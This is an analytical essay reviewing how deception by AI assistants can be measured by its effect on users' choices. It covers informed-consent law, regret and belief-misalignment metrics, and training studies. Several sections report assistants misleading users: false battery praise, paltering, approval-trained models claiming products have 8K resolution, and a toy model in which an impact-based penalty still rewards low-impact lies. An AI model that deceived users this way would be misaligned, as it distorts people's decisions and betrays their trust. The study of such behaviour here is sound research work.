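Suppose everyone who asks about the refurbished laptop gains 100 from a good battery and loses *L* from a worn one, where *L* is spread evenly between 0 and 400 across users. An honest answer would lead them all to put the probability of a good battery at 0.75, but the assistant's praise raises it to 0.9. At 0.75, buying is worth 75 − 0.25*L*, so it is the best choice only if *L* is below 300. At 0.9, it is worth 90 − 0.1*L*, which is positive for all of these users.

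| Loss from a worn battery | Share of users | Best choice at 0.75 | Best choice at 0.9 | Average decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 300 | 75% | Buy | Buy | 0 |
| 300 to 400 | 25% | Do not buy | Buy | 12.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | | | 3.125 |

The *decision impact* of a message is its effect across all the users it may reach, measured as either the probability that it changes a user's choice or the expected decision loss. Here the probability is 25% and the expected loss is 3.125.

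The average user, with *L* at 200, is the traveller from the earlier examples. This user buys either way and loses nothing, so a developer who tested the message on a typical customer would conclude that it was harmless. But a quarter of users lose 12.5 on average and at most 25, while the rest lose nothing. A developer who tolerates an average loss of 5 across all users would also allow the message, although the quarter who lose would be right to object to it.

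Neither figure describes the person in the conversation. Someone with *L* at 380 loses 20, and someone with *L* at 100 loses nothing.

### The surgeon's list of risks

The oldest worked example comes from medicine. A patient who suffers a complication that the doctor never mentioned can sue for lack of informed consent, but in nearly every American state the patient has to show that the procedure would have been refused if the doctor had disclosed the risk. Merz (1991), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Medical Informed Consent Doctrine*, calls this change in choice "decisional causation".

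Most courts at the time asked whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would have refused, while a small minority asked whether this particular patient would have. The majority distrusted the patient's own account because hindsight biases it, and people are also too optimistic beforehand. In one California case, a patient answered "Then I'm not going to be the one" when a doctor warned that one operation in a hundred led to infection.

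Courts also agreed that doctors need not disclose everything, which is sensible when a state medical society could list 156 known risks of a single back operation. But they drew no clear line, and although one commentator inferred a 1% threshold from the cases, Merz considered that premature. After comparing the verdicts, Merz concluded that it is difficult to separate what doctors must disclose from what they need not.

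In 1993, Merz, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues tried to calculate the line. They chose carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck that lowers the risk of stroke. The method, as Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, describes it, was to build an explicit model of the patient's decision and then compute how learning about each risk would affect the expected utility of the choice, assuming that patients decide rationally. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines, printed the results in its 2011 guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits*:

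| Risk of the operation | Patients who would decline if they knew of it |
|---|---|
| Death | 15% |
| Stroke | 5% |
| Facial paralysis | 3% |
| Heart attack | 1.1% |
| Lung damage | 0.9% |
| Headache | 0.8% |
| Repeat surgery | 0.4% |
| Tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck) | 0.2% |
| Stomach upset | 0.09% |
| Broken teeth | 0.01% |

These are probabilities that a choice changes, like the 25% in the laptop example, and they don't measure the size of the loss. The risk of broken teeth would deter only the few patients for whom the surgery is barely worthwhile even without that risk, so they would lose very little by having it.

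Fischhoff, who wrote this chapter of the guide, proposes that an adequate leaflet must cover whatever "might affect a significant fraction of users' choices". The word "might" is as loose here as in the standard the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *TSC*, but "a significant fraction" sets a threshold. He thinks the top three risks are enough to meet this standard for most patients, though doctors should not hide the other risks. The short list would be less adequate if heart attacks mattered especially to some patients whom policy makers wanted to protect. He leaves it to policy makers to decide how large a fraction is significant and whether all patients count equally.

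The other seven risks add up to 3.5%, slightly more than facial paralysis. If patients are spread evenly around the point of indifference, omitting all seven from a leaflet would affect about as many decisions as omitting facial paralysis alone.

The numbers also rest on strong assumptions. Fischhoff points out that the model's patients start out knowing nothing and need only a few quantities to finish their calculation. He thinks the first assumption often holds for medical procedures. It seems least likely to hold for the top row, since many people already know that surgery can kill, and telling them would not change their minds.

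It is also unclear whether the percentages are predictions. The table heading in the guide refers to patients who "would decline", while the text refers to patients who "should", which is closer to what the model computes. *Non-Persuasive Communication* (Fischhoff, 2008), a set of slides for an FDA committee, covers several examples under the headings of analysis, design and evaluation. The evaluation entry for this example is "None …".

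The slides also describe a study that did involve potential users. Eggers and Fischhoff (2004) asked people to interpret possible labels for saw palmetto, a herb that some men take for an enlarged prostate, and then predicted how many would make a good or a bad choice. According to their model, a third of the men should take the herb.

| Label | Would take it but should not | Should take it but would not | Right choice |
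|---|---|---|---|
| No health claim | 2% | 30% | 68% |
| Health claim | 45% | 13% | 42% |
| First health claim with disclaimer | 40% | 14% | 46% |
| Second health claim with disclaimer | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The court-required disclaimer, which stated that the FDA had not evaluated the claim, hardly helped the first claim. In the FDA guide, Fischhoff explains that many people misread it, and some thought it meant the herb was so effective that the agency tolerated its side effects. Yet he judges that the disclaimer seemed to do no harm. The decision could go badly wrong only if a man treated himself with the herb and left a serious illness undetected, and none of the men in the study had enough faith in saw palmetto to do that for long. So a label can lead more than half of its readers to a wrong choice and still cause little loss.

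### Asking the user

Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask users how much each outcome matters to them, and researchers have a standard way of doing this. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, a randomised trial about statins, participants imagined that they had high cholesterol. They first rated how hard they would find getting heart disease, paying $50 a month and taking a pill every day, each on a 100-point scale from "no problem" to "very difficult". Then they read a randomly chosen description of the pills' benefit and decided whether to take them.

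People state their preferences before they see the message, so it cannot influence those preferences, which avoids the hindsight that worries the courts. But ratings are not utilities. In the scenario, statins cut the ten-year risk of heart disease by 30%, from 6% to 4.2%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. If the ratings were utilities, someone who gave heart disease the maximum of 100 should refuse the pills whenever the cost and the daily routine together scored more than 1.8, which would rule out nearly everybody. The ratings show who worries more about what, but an analyst who wants a decision loss has to convert them into utilities somehow.

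It is better to ask the laptop buyer about the choice itself: "Would you still buy it if there were a one in four chance that the battery is worn?" The answer separates users with *L* above 300 from the rest without needing a scale. The question also tells the user the actual probability, so the assistant no longer has a false impression to assess. Vaguer questions reveal information too, since a user who is asked how much a weak battery would bother them will start to wonder about the battery. Telling someone a fact is often the easiest way to find out whether it would change their choice.

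Asking the user makes more sense when dozens of facts might be relevant and the assistant needs to know which to put first. It requires an extra exchange and some personal information. People will usually say whether they travel a lot, but may not want to explain that they couldn't afford to replace the laptop.

### Inferring preferences from the conversation

The user may already have said enough to estimate the effect on their choice. Suppose people who mention frequent travel have values of *L* spread evenly from 200 to 400, and people who mention a desk and a socket have values spread evenly from 0 to 200. The praise then changes the best choice of half the travellers, with an expected loss of 6.25, and of none of the desk workers. Without the remark, the estimate for either group would be the average, 3.125.

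Even the topic of a user's question is evidence of what matters to them. People who ask about a laptop's battery probably care more about batteries than laptop buyers in general do, so an estimate based on all buyers would understate the battery's effect on their choices.

Choices are harder to interpret than remarks, because a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. If a user turned down a similar laptop last week, the assistant might infer that a worn battery would bother them a lot. If the user was then 75% confident in that laptop's battery, refusing it implies an *L* above 300. If they were only 50% confident, it implies only an *L* above 100, and the praise might not affect them at all. To infer preferences from behaviour, the assistant needs to know what the user believed at the time. A purchase is just as ambiguous, since the user may have trusted the battery or not cared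 about it.

Inference requires no effort from the user, but it intrudes more on their privacy than asking does. Users choose what to put in an answer, but they have no such control over what an assistant works out from months of conversation about money, health or a sick parent. The profile that could be used to identify who has most to lose from a bad battery could also be used to identify who is easiest to sell one to. An assistant with a stake in the sale could also exploit the errors in its estimate.

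### Simulating users with a language model

A developer can also use a language model to simulate users. The developer gives the model a description of a person and the honest answer, records whether the simulated person buys, and then repeats the test with the same description and the misleading message. This costs little, exposes nobody to deception, and needs no personal data beyond what the descriptions contain.

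A simulation can also measure the change in each individual's choice, as the definition requires, which no experiment on people can do. A simulated user can get both the praise and the honest answer with everything else held fixed, while a real user who has heard the praise cannot go back and hear the honest answer for the first time.

Nobody can check these individual results directly. Researchers can compare the simulated share of buyers with the share in a real group, but even a good match may hide errors. Suppose the simulated users have values of *L* spread evenly from 100 to 300. Their average is 200, as in the real population, so a developer who compared only averages would see no problem. But no simulated user has an *L* above 300, so the simulation would predict that no one's choice changes, when the true share is a quarter. A simulation that produces only moderate users will miss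 the users who bear the loss.

Any comparison of simulated users with real ones should cover the spread of choices under both messages. Its results may not extend to other kinds of choices, so a simulation that predicts survey answers may still fail to predict purchases. Using the same model as both assistant and user adds a further risk, because the model is likely to miss the same things about people in both roles.

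### Experiments on real choices

Randomised experiments can estimate this effect without a theory of preferences. Researchers randomly assign people to different messages and compare their choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues ran such a trial with 233 people, who discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some had a neutral assistant, and others had one that tried to manipulate them. Those with a manipulative assistant were significantly more likely than those with a neutral one to shift their preferences towards harmful options and away from the best ones.

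This is strong evidence that a manipulative assistant can move stated preferences in the wrong direction. The decisions were hypothetical, though, to avoid exposing anyone to actual risks. When nothing is at stake, people may be easier to sway, or they may pay less attention to the assistant. Calling that direction wrong also depends on a prior judgement about which options are harmful, and in a real purchase that would depend on the user's own *L*.

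Hackenburg and colleagues measured real behaviour in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In text conversations, they compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. AI changed attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did. It also raised giving by between 16.6 and 26.0 points over a control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6.

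Such a result shows that a conversation with an AI system can change what people do, but it doesn't show that anyone had a false impression. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms specified in advance. These included emotional activation and anticipated regret, but also information about the issue and about what a donation achieves. If a donor gave because of accurate facts about the charity, the conversation may have brought them closer to the choice they would have made under the honest belief. To measure materiality, an experiment needs a group that gets the honest answer, because a control group that hears nothing relevant shows only what people choose without an answer.

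Even with the right comparison, an experiment measures only the net change, not who changed. If 40% buy after an honest answer and 50% after a misleading one, the message may have changed the choices of as few as 10% of people, or as many as 90% if 50% switched to buying and 40% switched away. In the laptop example, however, 75% would buy after the honest answer and 100% after the praise, so the praise put nobody off and exactly 25% switched.

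An experiment that varies the price can also recover the decision loss. Suppose the shop offers random discounts to honestly informed users, and 75% buy at full price, 85% with 10 off, 95% with 20 off and all of them with 25 off. Then a quarter of users need a discount of up to 25, and 12.5 on average, to make the purchase worthwhile. These are the same users who buy at full price after the praise. Multiplying 12.5 by a quarter gives the decision loss of 3.125 from the start, without asking anyone to state a preference. The calculation assumes that people respond to prices as expected utility predicts and that money is an acceptable scale for their losses.

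The main drawback is the number of participants needed. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in purchases from 50% to 75%, researchers need fewer than a hundred people in each group, but for a rise from 50% to 51%, they need about 40,000 in each. An effect as small as the one Merz and his colleagues calculated for heart attacks would therefore take a very large study to confirm. Researchers also have to mislead some of the participants, so they use either imaginary stakes or small real ones.

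### Choices that depart from expected utility

Every method except the experiment assumes at some point that people pick the option with the highest expected utility. Fischhoff gives familiar counterexamples, which psychologists call *framing effects*. A payment may look worse than a gamble when labelled a "sure loss" and better when labelled an "insurance premium". A health programme may be more attractive if its description mentions the lives it will save rather than the lives that will still be lost.

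A message may change a choice without changing any belief. An assistant could write that nine in ten of these batteries are good, or that one in ten is worn. A user who understands either sentence will believe that a battery has a 0.9 probability of being good, but may buy after reading the first and refuse after reading the second. If 0.9 is also the honest belief, neither wording leaves a false impression, and the decision loss is zero whatever the user does. An experiment comparing the two wordings would still record a large effect on choices.

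The opposite also happens. Some people whose best choice has changed still do what they were going to do anyway. Suppose the model predicts that the praise will turn 250 of 1,000 laptop users from refusing to buying, but only 150 of them switch. The other 750 ought to buy at 0.75, but suppose the word "refurbished" would put off 50 of them after an honest answer, and the praise wins those 50 over. Purchases rise from 700 to 900, and an analyst who sees the 200 extra buyers might think the model was nearly right.

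If the users who switch are typical of their group, the 150 lose 12.5 each on average, for a total of 1,875. The 50 gain 37.5 each on average, because that is what buying is worth to them under the honest belief, so their total gain is also 1,875. Judged by actual behaviour, the false praise has caused these users no net loss.

That describes the outcome accurately but is a poor way to judge the message. The 50 reluctant buyers needed a reason to stop worrying about refurbished machines, and an honest answer could have included one. The praise helped them only because they were already making the opposite mistake. A developer who estimates decision loss from behaviour should therefore report the gains and losses separately, and should try the best honest wording before concluding that a false one did no damage.

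## Do choice-based measures agree with what people call deception?

Decision loss measures harm to the user, however a developer estimates it. To test whether it also matches what people mean by "deception", a few researchers have asked people to rate conversations and compared the ratings with a formula's scores.

### A listener who would have done better alone

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define deception as a loss to the listener. In their example, Sam is selling a house to Luca and tells Luca something about its features, which Sam knows. Luca updates a belief about the house, to a degree that depends on how honest Luca thinks Sam is, and then picks the action with the highest expected reward, such as signing up for a showing. Sam is deceptive if Luca would have done better by acting on the earlier belief. The size of this loss is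 the *regret*.

The researchers did not just count false statements because nobody can tell the whole truth, true statements can mislead, and a false statement may bring the listener closer to the truth or to what they want.

In their text, positive regret means that the speaker is deceptive, zero means neutral and negative means altruistic. But the formula they print has the opposite sign:

Regret = expected reward after the conversation − expected reward on the earlier belief

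Suppose a laptop user starts at 0.5 and would not buy. The assistant praises a battery that it knows is worn, and the user buys. The user gets −200 instead of 0, so the printed formula gives a regret of −200, which would make the assistant altruistic. Swapping the two terms gives +200 and fits everything else in the paper, so the printed order is presumably a mistake. A developer who penalized regret as printed would train a system to harm its listeners.

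The formula also doesn't specify the listener's reward, and the paper uses two versions. In *task regret*, the reward is whatever the listener cares about in the final outcome. In *belief regret*, it is the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. If the traveller's belief goes from 0.75 to 0.9 when the battery is worn, the task regret is 0 because they buy the laptop either way. The belief regret is positive because their belief has moved 0.15 further from the truth.

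The researchers see this flexibility as an advantage, since a suitable reward function lets the regret formula count white lies and misleading truths as deception. However, it also leaves whoever picks the reward function to decide whether deception is about choices or beliefs.

To see which version matches human intuition, Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people ten randomly chosen exchanges from each of three scenarios: a buyer and seller discussing a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, and two colleagues making small talk. A language model had turned the speaker's moves into ordinary sentences. The participants rated how deceptive each exchange was from 1 to 5, for a total of 1,500 ratings. The table shows how well each measure correlates with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

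| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret correlates more strongly with people's deception ratings than task regret does in all three scenarios. Based on the squared correlations, task regret accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings in the house scenario, and belief regret for about 45%. In the nutrition scenario, they account for only 3% and 6%. The paper suggests that ratings are noisy there because it is unclear how the listener interprets what the nutritionist tells them.

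The combined score does best, but some of its advantage was guaranteed. Its weights come from a regression on the ratings, with no reported test on new ones, and a fitted mixture can't do worse than the better of its two measures on the data used to fit it. With 500 ratings per scenario and presumably only two weights to fit, this effect should be tiny, whereas the actual gains are 4 to 9 percentage points of explained variation. Task regret therefore seems to add something that belief regret misses, which suggests that people pay some attention to consequences when they judge how deceptive someone was.

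This is weak evidence about whether a changed choice is what distinguishes deception. Task regret is zero for both a huge lie and a trivial one if neither changes the listener's choice, while a rater can give one a 5 and the other a 1. That alone would lower the correlation between regret and the ratings. The raters were also onlookers who may not have known exactly what the buyer wanted. They gave a single score for deceptiveness, which could reflect either how sure they were that deception had happened or how bad they thought it was.

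The paper raises a harder case, in which a listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that affect their reward. For example, an assistant might correct a user's mistake about the battery while leaving them with false beliefs about the webcam and speakers, which they will never use. Belief regret could then be positive and task regret negative. The paper leaves open whether this counts as deception.

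### A measure without a decision

The group's next paper removes the listener's decision from the measure. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had language models talk to each other, one as a speaker with something to gain and the other as a trusting listener. The speaker tried to attract a buyer to a house showing, improve a patient's diet, persuade someone to donate part of a $2 bonus to charity, or bargain over some books, hats and balls. Another model then estimated what the listener believed about each relevant fact at each point. The proposed measure is *belief misalignment*:

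(distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / number of speaker turns

According to its abstract, the paper compares this measure with five established ones, but the text defines and reports only four. In three of them, a judge model evaluates the speaker's words by labeling each turn as deceptive or not, rating it from 1 to 5, or checking it for false information. The fourth is "deceptive regret", which the paper attributes to the 2024 work but defines differently, as the average size of the change in the listener's beliefs per turn. This version includes no reward or choice and does not account for whether the beliefs got better or worse.

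In one of the paper's examples, a buyer starts out believing that a house has all five of the features under discussion, when it has only three. The seller answers every question truthfully, and the buyer ends up with correct beliefs. Belief misalignment is −0.67, as it should be for an honest seller, but regret is 2, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.5 in this task. This is a failure of the 2025 definition, though the paper presents it as a failure of regret itself. Under the 2024 definition, with its sign corrected, this seller would not count as deceptive for making the buyer's beliefs more accurate.

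Twenty annotators rated 60 of the dialogues. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings, at 0.79, followed by the new regret measure at 0.74. The three measures based on the speaker's words had correlations between 0.58 and 0.67. With only 60 dialogues, the true correlation for belief misalignment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.87, so it may not be better than regret. The comparison also can't show whether choice matters, because none of the measures refers to the listener's choice.

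The dialogues also leave out cases that would distinguish a statement's effect on beliefs from its effect on choices. In an appendix, Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer, who needs many bedrooms, infers that it has those too and wastes a trip. Another seller falsely calls a small house big, and the buyer correctly concludes that it has plenty of bedrooms. The researchers excluded such links between features because they thought human annotators would struggle to judge them reliably. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that honest information can only help the listener in these dialogues.

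Belief misalignment uses the listener's earlier belief as its baseline, so a speaker gets no penalty for leaving an existing mistake in place. In the paper's example of deception by omission, a charity worker never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children, and the donor ends up believing that it has. But according to the printed beliefs, the donor already thought so before the conversation. The positive score of 0.25 comes from two other beliefs that became less accurate, and both make the charity look less attractive. The donor ends up thinking that it has high administrative costs and that it isn't planning a community kitchen, although the worker has talked about the kitchen at length. The score matches the sensible verdict that the worker deceived the donor, but it is probably an artefact of a poor estimate of the donor's beliefs.

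The paper's laptop example works better. A support agent knows that a laptop has a good processor and costs under $1,000, but is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When the customer asks about the touchscreen, the agent praises a "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up believing that the laptop has all five features they want, and accepts the recommendation. The measures that classify the agent's words as deceptive or not give 0, while belief misalignment gives 0.6. That figure appears to be the share of features the customer is wrong about at the end, which is closer than the formula to a comparison with an honest answer. It still doesn't measure whether a customer who wanted all five features would have accepted a laptop with two.

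The paper's best-known figure is that language models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns without being told to. The paper doesn't explain how this was calculated, but the figure matches the four-task average of the first measure, the share of turns that the judge model labels as deceptive (36%, 12%, 17% and 40%). If that is the source, the 26% measures how often a judge model thought a reply was intended to deceive, and doesn't measure belief misalignment or how often listeners chose differently as a result. The models, which include GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, are several generations old, so the figure should not be used as an estimate for current assistants.

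Ignoring choice has a practical advantage, since a developer can compute belief misalignment without knowing what the listener wants. When the researchers penalized belief misalignment in training, it fell to 0.11 in the house task, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model. The average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53, though scores varied widely in both cases.

### What misleading talk costs

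Other researchers have started from the user's losses. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for the truth, and distinguishes four forms: empty rhetoric, weasel words ("may help in some cases"), unverified claims, and *paltering*, or misleading someone with literally true statements. In its simulated marketplace, an assistant knows some or all of the features of several products, while the shopper sees only the prices and must rely on the assistant for other information before choosing.

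The researchers computed each shopper's utility from the choice they actually made and estimated by regression how it varied with each form of misleading talk. They did this for an assistant before and after training that rewards human approval:

| Form | Change in utility before training | Change in utility after training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
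| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

The two figures for empty rhetoric, and the figure for weasel words after training, are statistically indistinguishable from zero. After training, true but misleading statements are associated with larger losses than any other form, including claims made without evidence. A test for falsehoods alone would therefore miss the form that seems to harm shoppers the most.

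These figures probably reflect product quality as well as what the assistant wrote. An assistant has more reason to palter about a product that lacks the feature the shopper wants, and buying such a product lowers utility by itself. The regression includes the four forms of talk but not product quality, so some of the harm attributed to paltering may come from bad products. To estimate decision loss, Liang and colleagues would need to compare each shopper with one who received an honest answer about the same products. The assistants were also small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with the approval training added.

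The study also shows that people may not share a single idea of deception. When human participants judged which replies contained each form of bullshit, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A judge model matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the participants agreed. No formula can closely match individual judgements that vary this much, so disagreement among raters partly explains a weak correlation with their ratings.

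"Regret" has yet another meaning in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), which studies computer agents that differ in how deeply they can reason about each other. In one game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of twelve rounds and offers a share to a receiver. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver assumes that a sender either has a price limit and raises its offers after a refusal, or makes offers at random, in which case refusing is pointless. A more sophisticated sender opens with a generous offer to look random, then cuts its offers sharply while the receiver keeps accepting. On average it keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

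Alon and colleagues define deception as requiring that the deceiver expects to gain, that the victim forms a false belief, and that the victim acts in the deceiver's favour. Regret is the victim's expected reward minus that of an agent able to see through the bluff. This is close to a comparison with the honest belief, but the sign is again reversed, so a loss is negative. The victim can never observe what it would have earned with better insight, so Alon and colleagues estimate regret as the reward it received minus the reward it expected.

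That estimate measures disappointment, which is different from decision loss. For the traveller buying a laptop, averaged over the two possible states of the battery, the difference looks like this:

| Honest belief | Induced belief | Decision loss | Reward received − reward expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | −90 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0 | −45 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 70 | 0 |

In the second row, praise disappoints the user without changing their choice. In the third, a false warning leads the user to refuse a good purchase, but they expected nothing from refusing and got nothing, so they never notice. A developer who relied on complaints or low satisfaction to find deception would also miss the false warning.

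Some evaluations from 2026 come closer to measuring decision loss. *The Confidence Game* (2026) concerns people who decide whether to delegate a task to an AI agent that reports how confident it is. Its measure is the user's loss compared with having an honest agent, as a percentage of what an honest agent would add over doing the task alone:

100 × (welfare with honest agent − welfare with actual agent) / (welfare with honest agent − welfare with no agent)

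A figure above 100% means the user would have been better off without the agent. The paper calculates the figure for a naive user, who trusts the reports, and a sophisticated one, who responds to the agent's actual strategy. The difference between their losses is *exploitation*, which better judgement could prevent. The rest of the naive user's loss is *information destruction*, which no user can recover.

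In the earlier example of an assistant that praises every battery, a traveller who trusts the praise has a loss of 200% and one who knows the assistant's rule has a loss of 100%, so half the harm is exploitation and half is destroyed information. If the assistant instead reported the opposite of the truth, the trusting traveller's loss would be 300%, all of it exploitation, because a traveller who knew the rule would lose nothing.

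*The Confidence Game* attributes most of the measured harm to information destruction, so teaching users to be more sceptical would not fix it. As the share of able agents rises from none to all, the naive user's loss falls from 562% to 36% of the potential gains. These figures measure welfare losses for modelled users and aren't meant to match what people call deception.

### Part of the meaning, or a measure of the harm?

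Several definitions of deception require an effect on choice, including those of Alon and colleagues and the survey *AI Deception*. The FTC considers a practice deceptive only if it is material. A forum post, *Formalizing Deception*, defines deception in terms of the likelihood that the listener makes the wrong decision, although its author concedes that the definition has strange properties in simple examples. Such definitions are attractive because they ignore trivial inaccuracies, which are in nearly every answer.

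But such definitions make deception depend on things other than the message and the listener's state of mind, as in the case of the desk user whose friend asked about the battery. Suppose that a month after the desk user's purchase, the shop starts a trade-in scheme that pays more for good batteries. The user turns down a fair offer from someone else because the assistant had said the worn battery was as good as new. On these definitions, the assistant's claim becomes a deception only at this point. It is more natural to say that the assistant deceived the user at the start and that the deception later cost the user money.

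Helpful lies raise a similar difficulty. The 2024 regret definition classes a speaker as altruistic if a lie leads the listener to a better outcome. But people talk about deceiving someone for their own good, which would be a contradiction if deception had to leave the person worse off. A definition that requires only a changed choice, for better or worse, avoids this objection but not the one about the trade-in scheme.

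Newer evaluations of AI systems tend to measure whether a model lies separately from whether its lies succeed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models as agents dealing with a customer. It first checks that a model knows the relevant facts, then counts its false claims. A lie that the customer sees through still counts towards the deception rate, and the paper reports how often lies succeed as a separate figure.

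*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a preference for falsehood is deceit only if it arises partly from the advantage the speaker gains by misleading. Denying a real insider trade protects a model's gains, whereas falsely confessing to a trade it never made brings it nothing. A model that prefers the falsehood only in the first case is showing signs of deceit. By this test, an assistant on commission can be deceptive towards the desk user as well, because it praises worn batteries to win sales from other people. The effect on those people's choices is evidence of why the assistant misleads, even if the desk user's choice never changes.

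The ratings support the same conclusion, though not decisively. Measures of how much a message worsens beliefs match the ratings better than a measure of how much it worsens outcomes, and adding outcomes to the belief measures improves the match a little. We would expect this if people identify deception by its effect on beliefs and then judge it more harshly when it leaves someone worse off. Materiality is therefore better understood as a measure of how bad a deception is. The FTC's definition doesn't contradict this because, as Sobel observed, it suits an agency whose job is to protect consumers.

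A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this directly. Researchers could show people pairs of conversations in which the assistant tells the same lie and the user believes it equally, but the lie changes the user's choice in only one of them. They would then ask separately whether the assistant deceived the user and how serious it was. If materiality is part of what people mean by deception, fewer people should say the user was deceived when the choice stays the same. If materiality only measures severity, about as many people should say the user was deceived in either conversation, but their ratings of seriousness should differ.

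## When does a materiality test give a system a reason to deceive?

If materiality measures how serious a deception is, a developer might sensibly penalise a system in proportion to it, with the heaviest penalties for false impressions that change users' choices. But this training could encourage the system to mislead people when it predicts little effect on their choices. Whether it does depends on how much the system gains from a false statement, and on whether that gain shrinks along with the effect on the user.

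### A model of the incentive

A small model makes this exact. It is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a false statement changes the user's best choice with probability *d*, which is its decision impact in the sense of a probability. The system's score for making the statement has three parts:

- *a*, a gain that does not depend on the user's choice, such as a better rating for a reassuring answer, or the effort saved by not looking up the battery's service record
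- *B* × *d*, a gain that comes through the changed choice, such as commission on a laptop the user would otherwise have refused
- −*L* × *d*, a penalty in proportion to the impact (*L* is now a penalty on the system, not the user's loss from a worn battery)

An honest answer scores zero, so deceiving pays when *a* + *Bd* − *Ld* is greater than 0. If *L* is larger than *B*, that means

*d* < *a* / (*L* − *B*)

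With *a* = 1, *B* = 30 and *L* = 50, the limit is 1/20, or 0.05. A false statement with an impact of 0.02 scores 1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6, and one with an impact of 0.10 scores 1 + 3 − 5 = −1. The praise that changed the choices of a quarter of laptop users would score −4. The penalty therefore deters the deceptions the developer worried about most, but those that change fewer than one choice in twenty still score above zero.

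Raising *L* shrinks this region but cannot eliminate it. At *L* = 130 the limit falls to 0.01, but the system still gains the full *a* from a false statement that has no effect on anyone's choice, because the penalty for that statement is zero whatever the value of *L*. If *L* is smaller than *B*, the system gains from deceiving at every level of impact, and gains most when the impact is large.

The result depends on *a*. If the system gains only by changing the user's choice, *a* is 0 and the score is (*B* − *L*)*d*, which is never positive as long as *L* exceeds *B*. A lie that doesn't change the choice then gains the system nothing, so low impact creates no special incentive to lie. A sales assistant paid only by commission has no reason to lie to the desk user, who buys the laptop anyway. It might still lie if telling everyone the same thing takes less effort than working out who needs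 persuading, but the effort saved then counts toward *a*.

A lie that changes one choice in fifty arguably does little harm, so one could say the test is working as intended. This defense would be reasonable if *a* stood for something the user wanted, such as a shorter answer. It is less convincing when *a* is approval that the user gives only because they believe the lie. It also assumes that the system's estimate of *d* is right and that small effects stay small when added up across many users.

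### Gains from approval

Approval is a likely source of *a* because developers train assistants on people's ratings, and people usually rate an answer before they see the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this in a simulated shop like the one the same group used for *Machine Bullshit*. After talking to the assistant, the shopper chose one of three products or none, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The researchers also computed the shopper's true utility: −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

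As the assistant trained on these immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, a shopper wanted 8K resolution, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the products had it when none did.

The remedy was to delay the shopper's rating until a language model had simulated what happened after the shopper's choice, for instance whether the television turned out to have 8K. Trained this way, the assistant admitted that no product had 8K, and true utility rose above zero. The simulation must be independent of what the assistant told the shopper, so that raising the shopper's hopes cannot improve the simulated outcome, but it doesn't have to be accurate.

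The assistants were small models and a larger language model played the shoppers, but in a study with human participants, training on delayed ratings improved both utility and satisfaction. The result is good evidence that immediate approval can reward false statements. These statements were harmful because shoppers bought the wrong products. In terms of the model, immediate ratings supply *a* but not *L*.

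Delayed ratings restore the penalty for bad purchases, much as *L* × *d* does, but both miss lies that don't change the outcome. If the assistant tells the desk user that a worn battery is as good as new, the laptop still works well on the desk, and the user gives the same high rating a month later. Like complaints, delayed ratings can also miss a false warning, unless the person giving the rating learns about the options they turned down. In one version, called oracle hindsight, the evaluator does see the full information. A developer would also have to either wait months for some outcomes from real users or trust the simulation.

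### Does a small cost to the listener make lying more likely?

The model assumes that a deceiver's behaviour responds to the effect on the listener, as it does in people. In an experiment in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (Gneezy, 2005), one player knew what two options would pay each player and sent the other a message about which was better for the recipient. *Deception: The Role of Guilt* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) summarises the results: people deceived mainly when they stood to gain a lot or when the lie cost the other person little.

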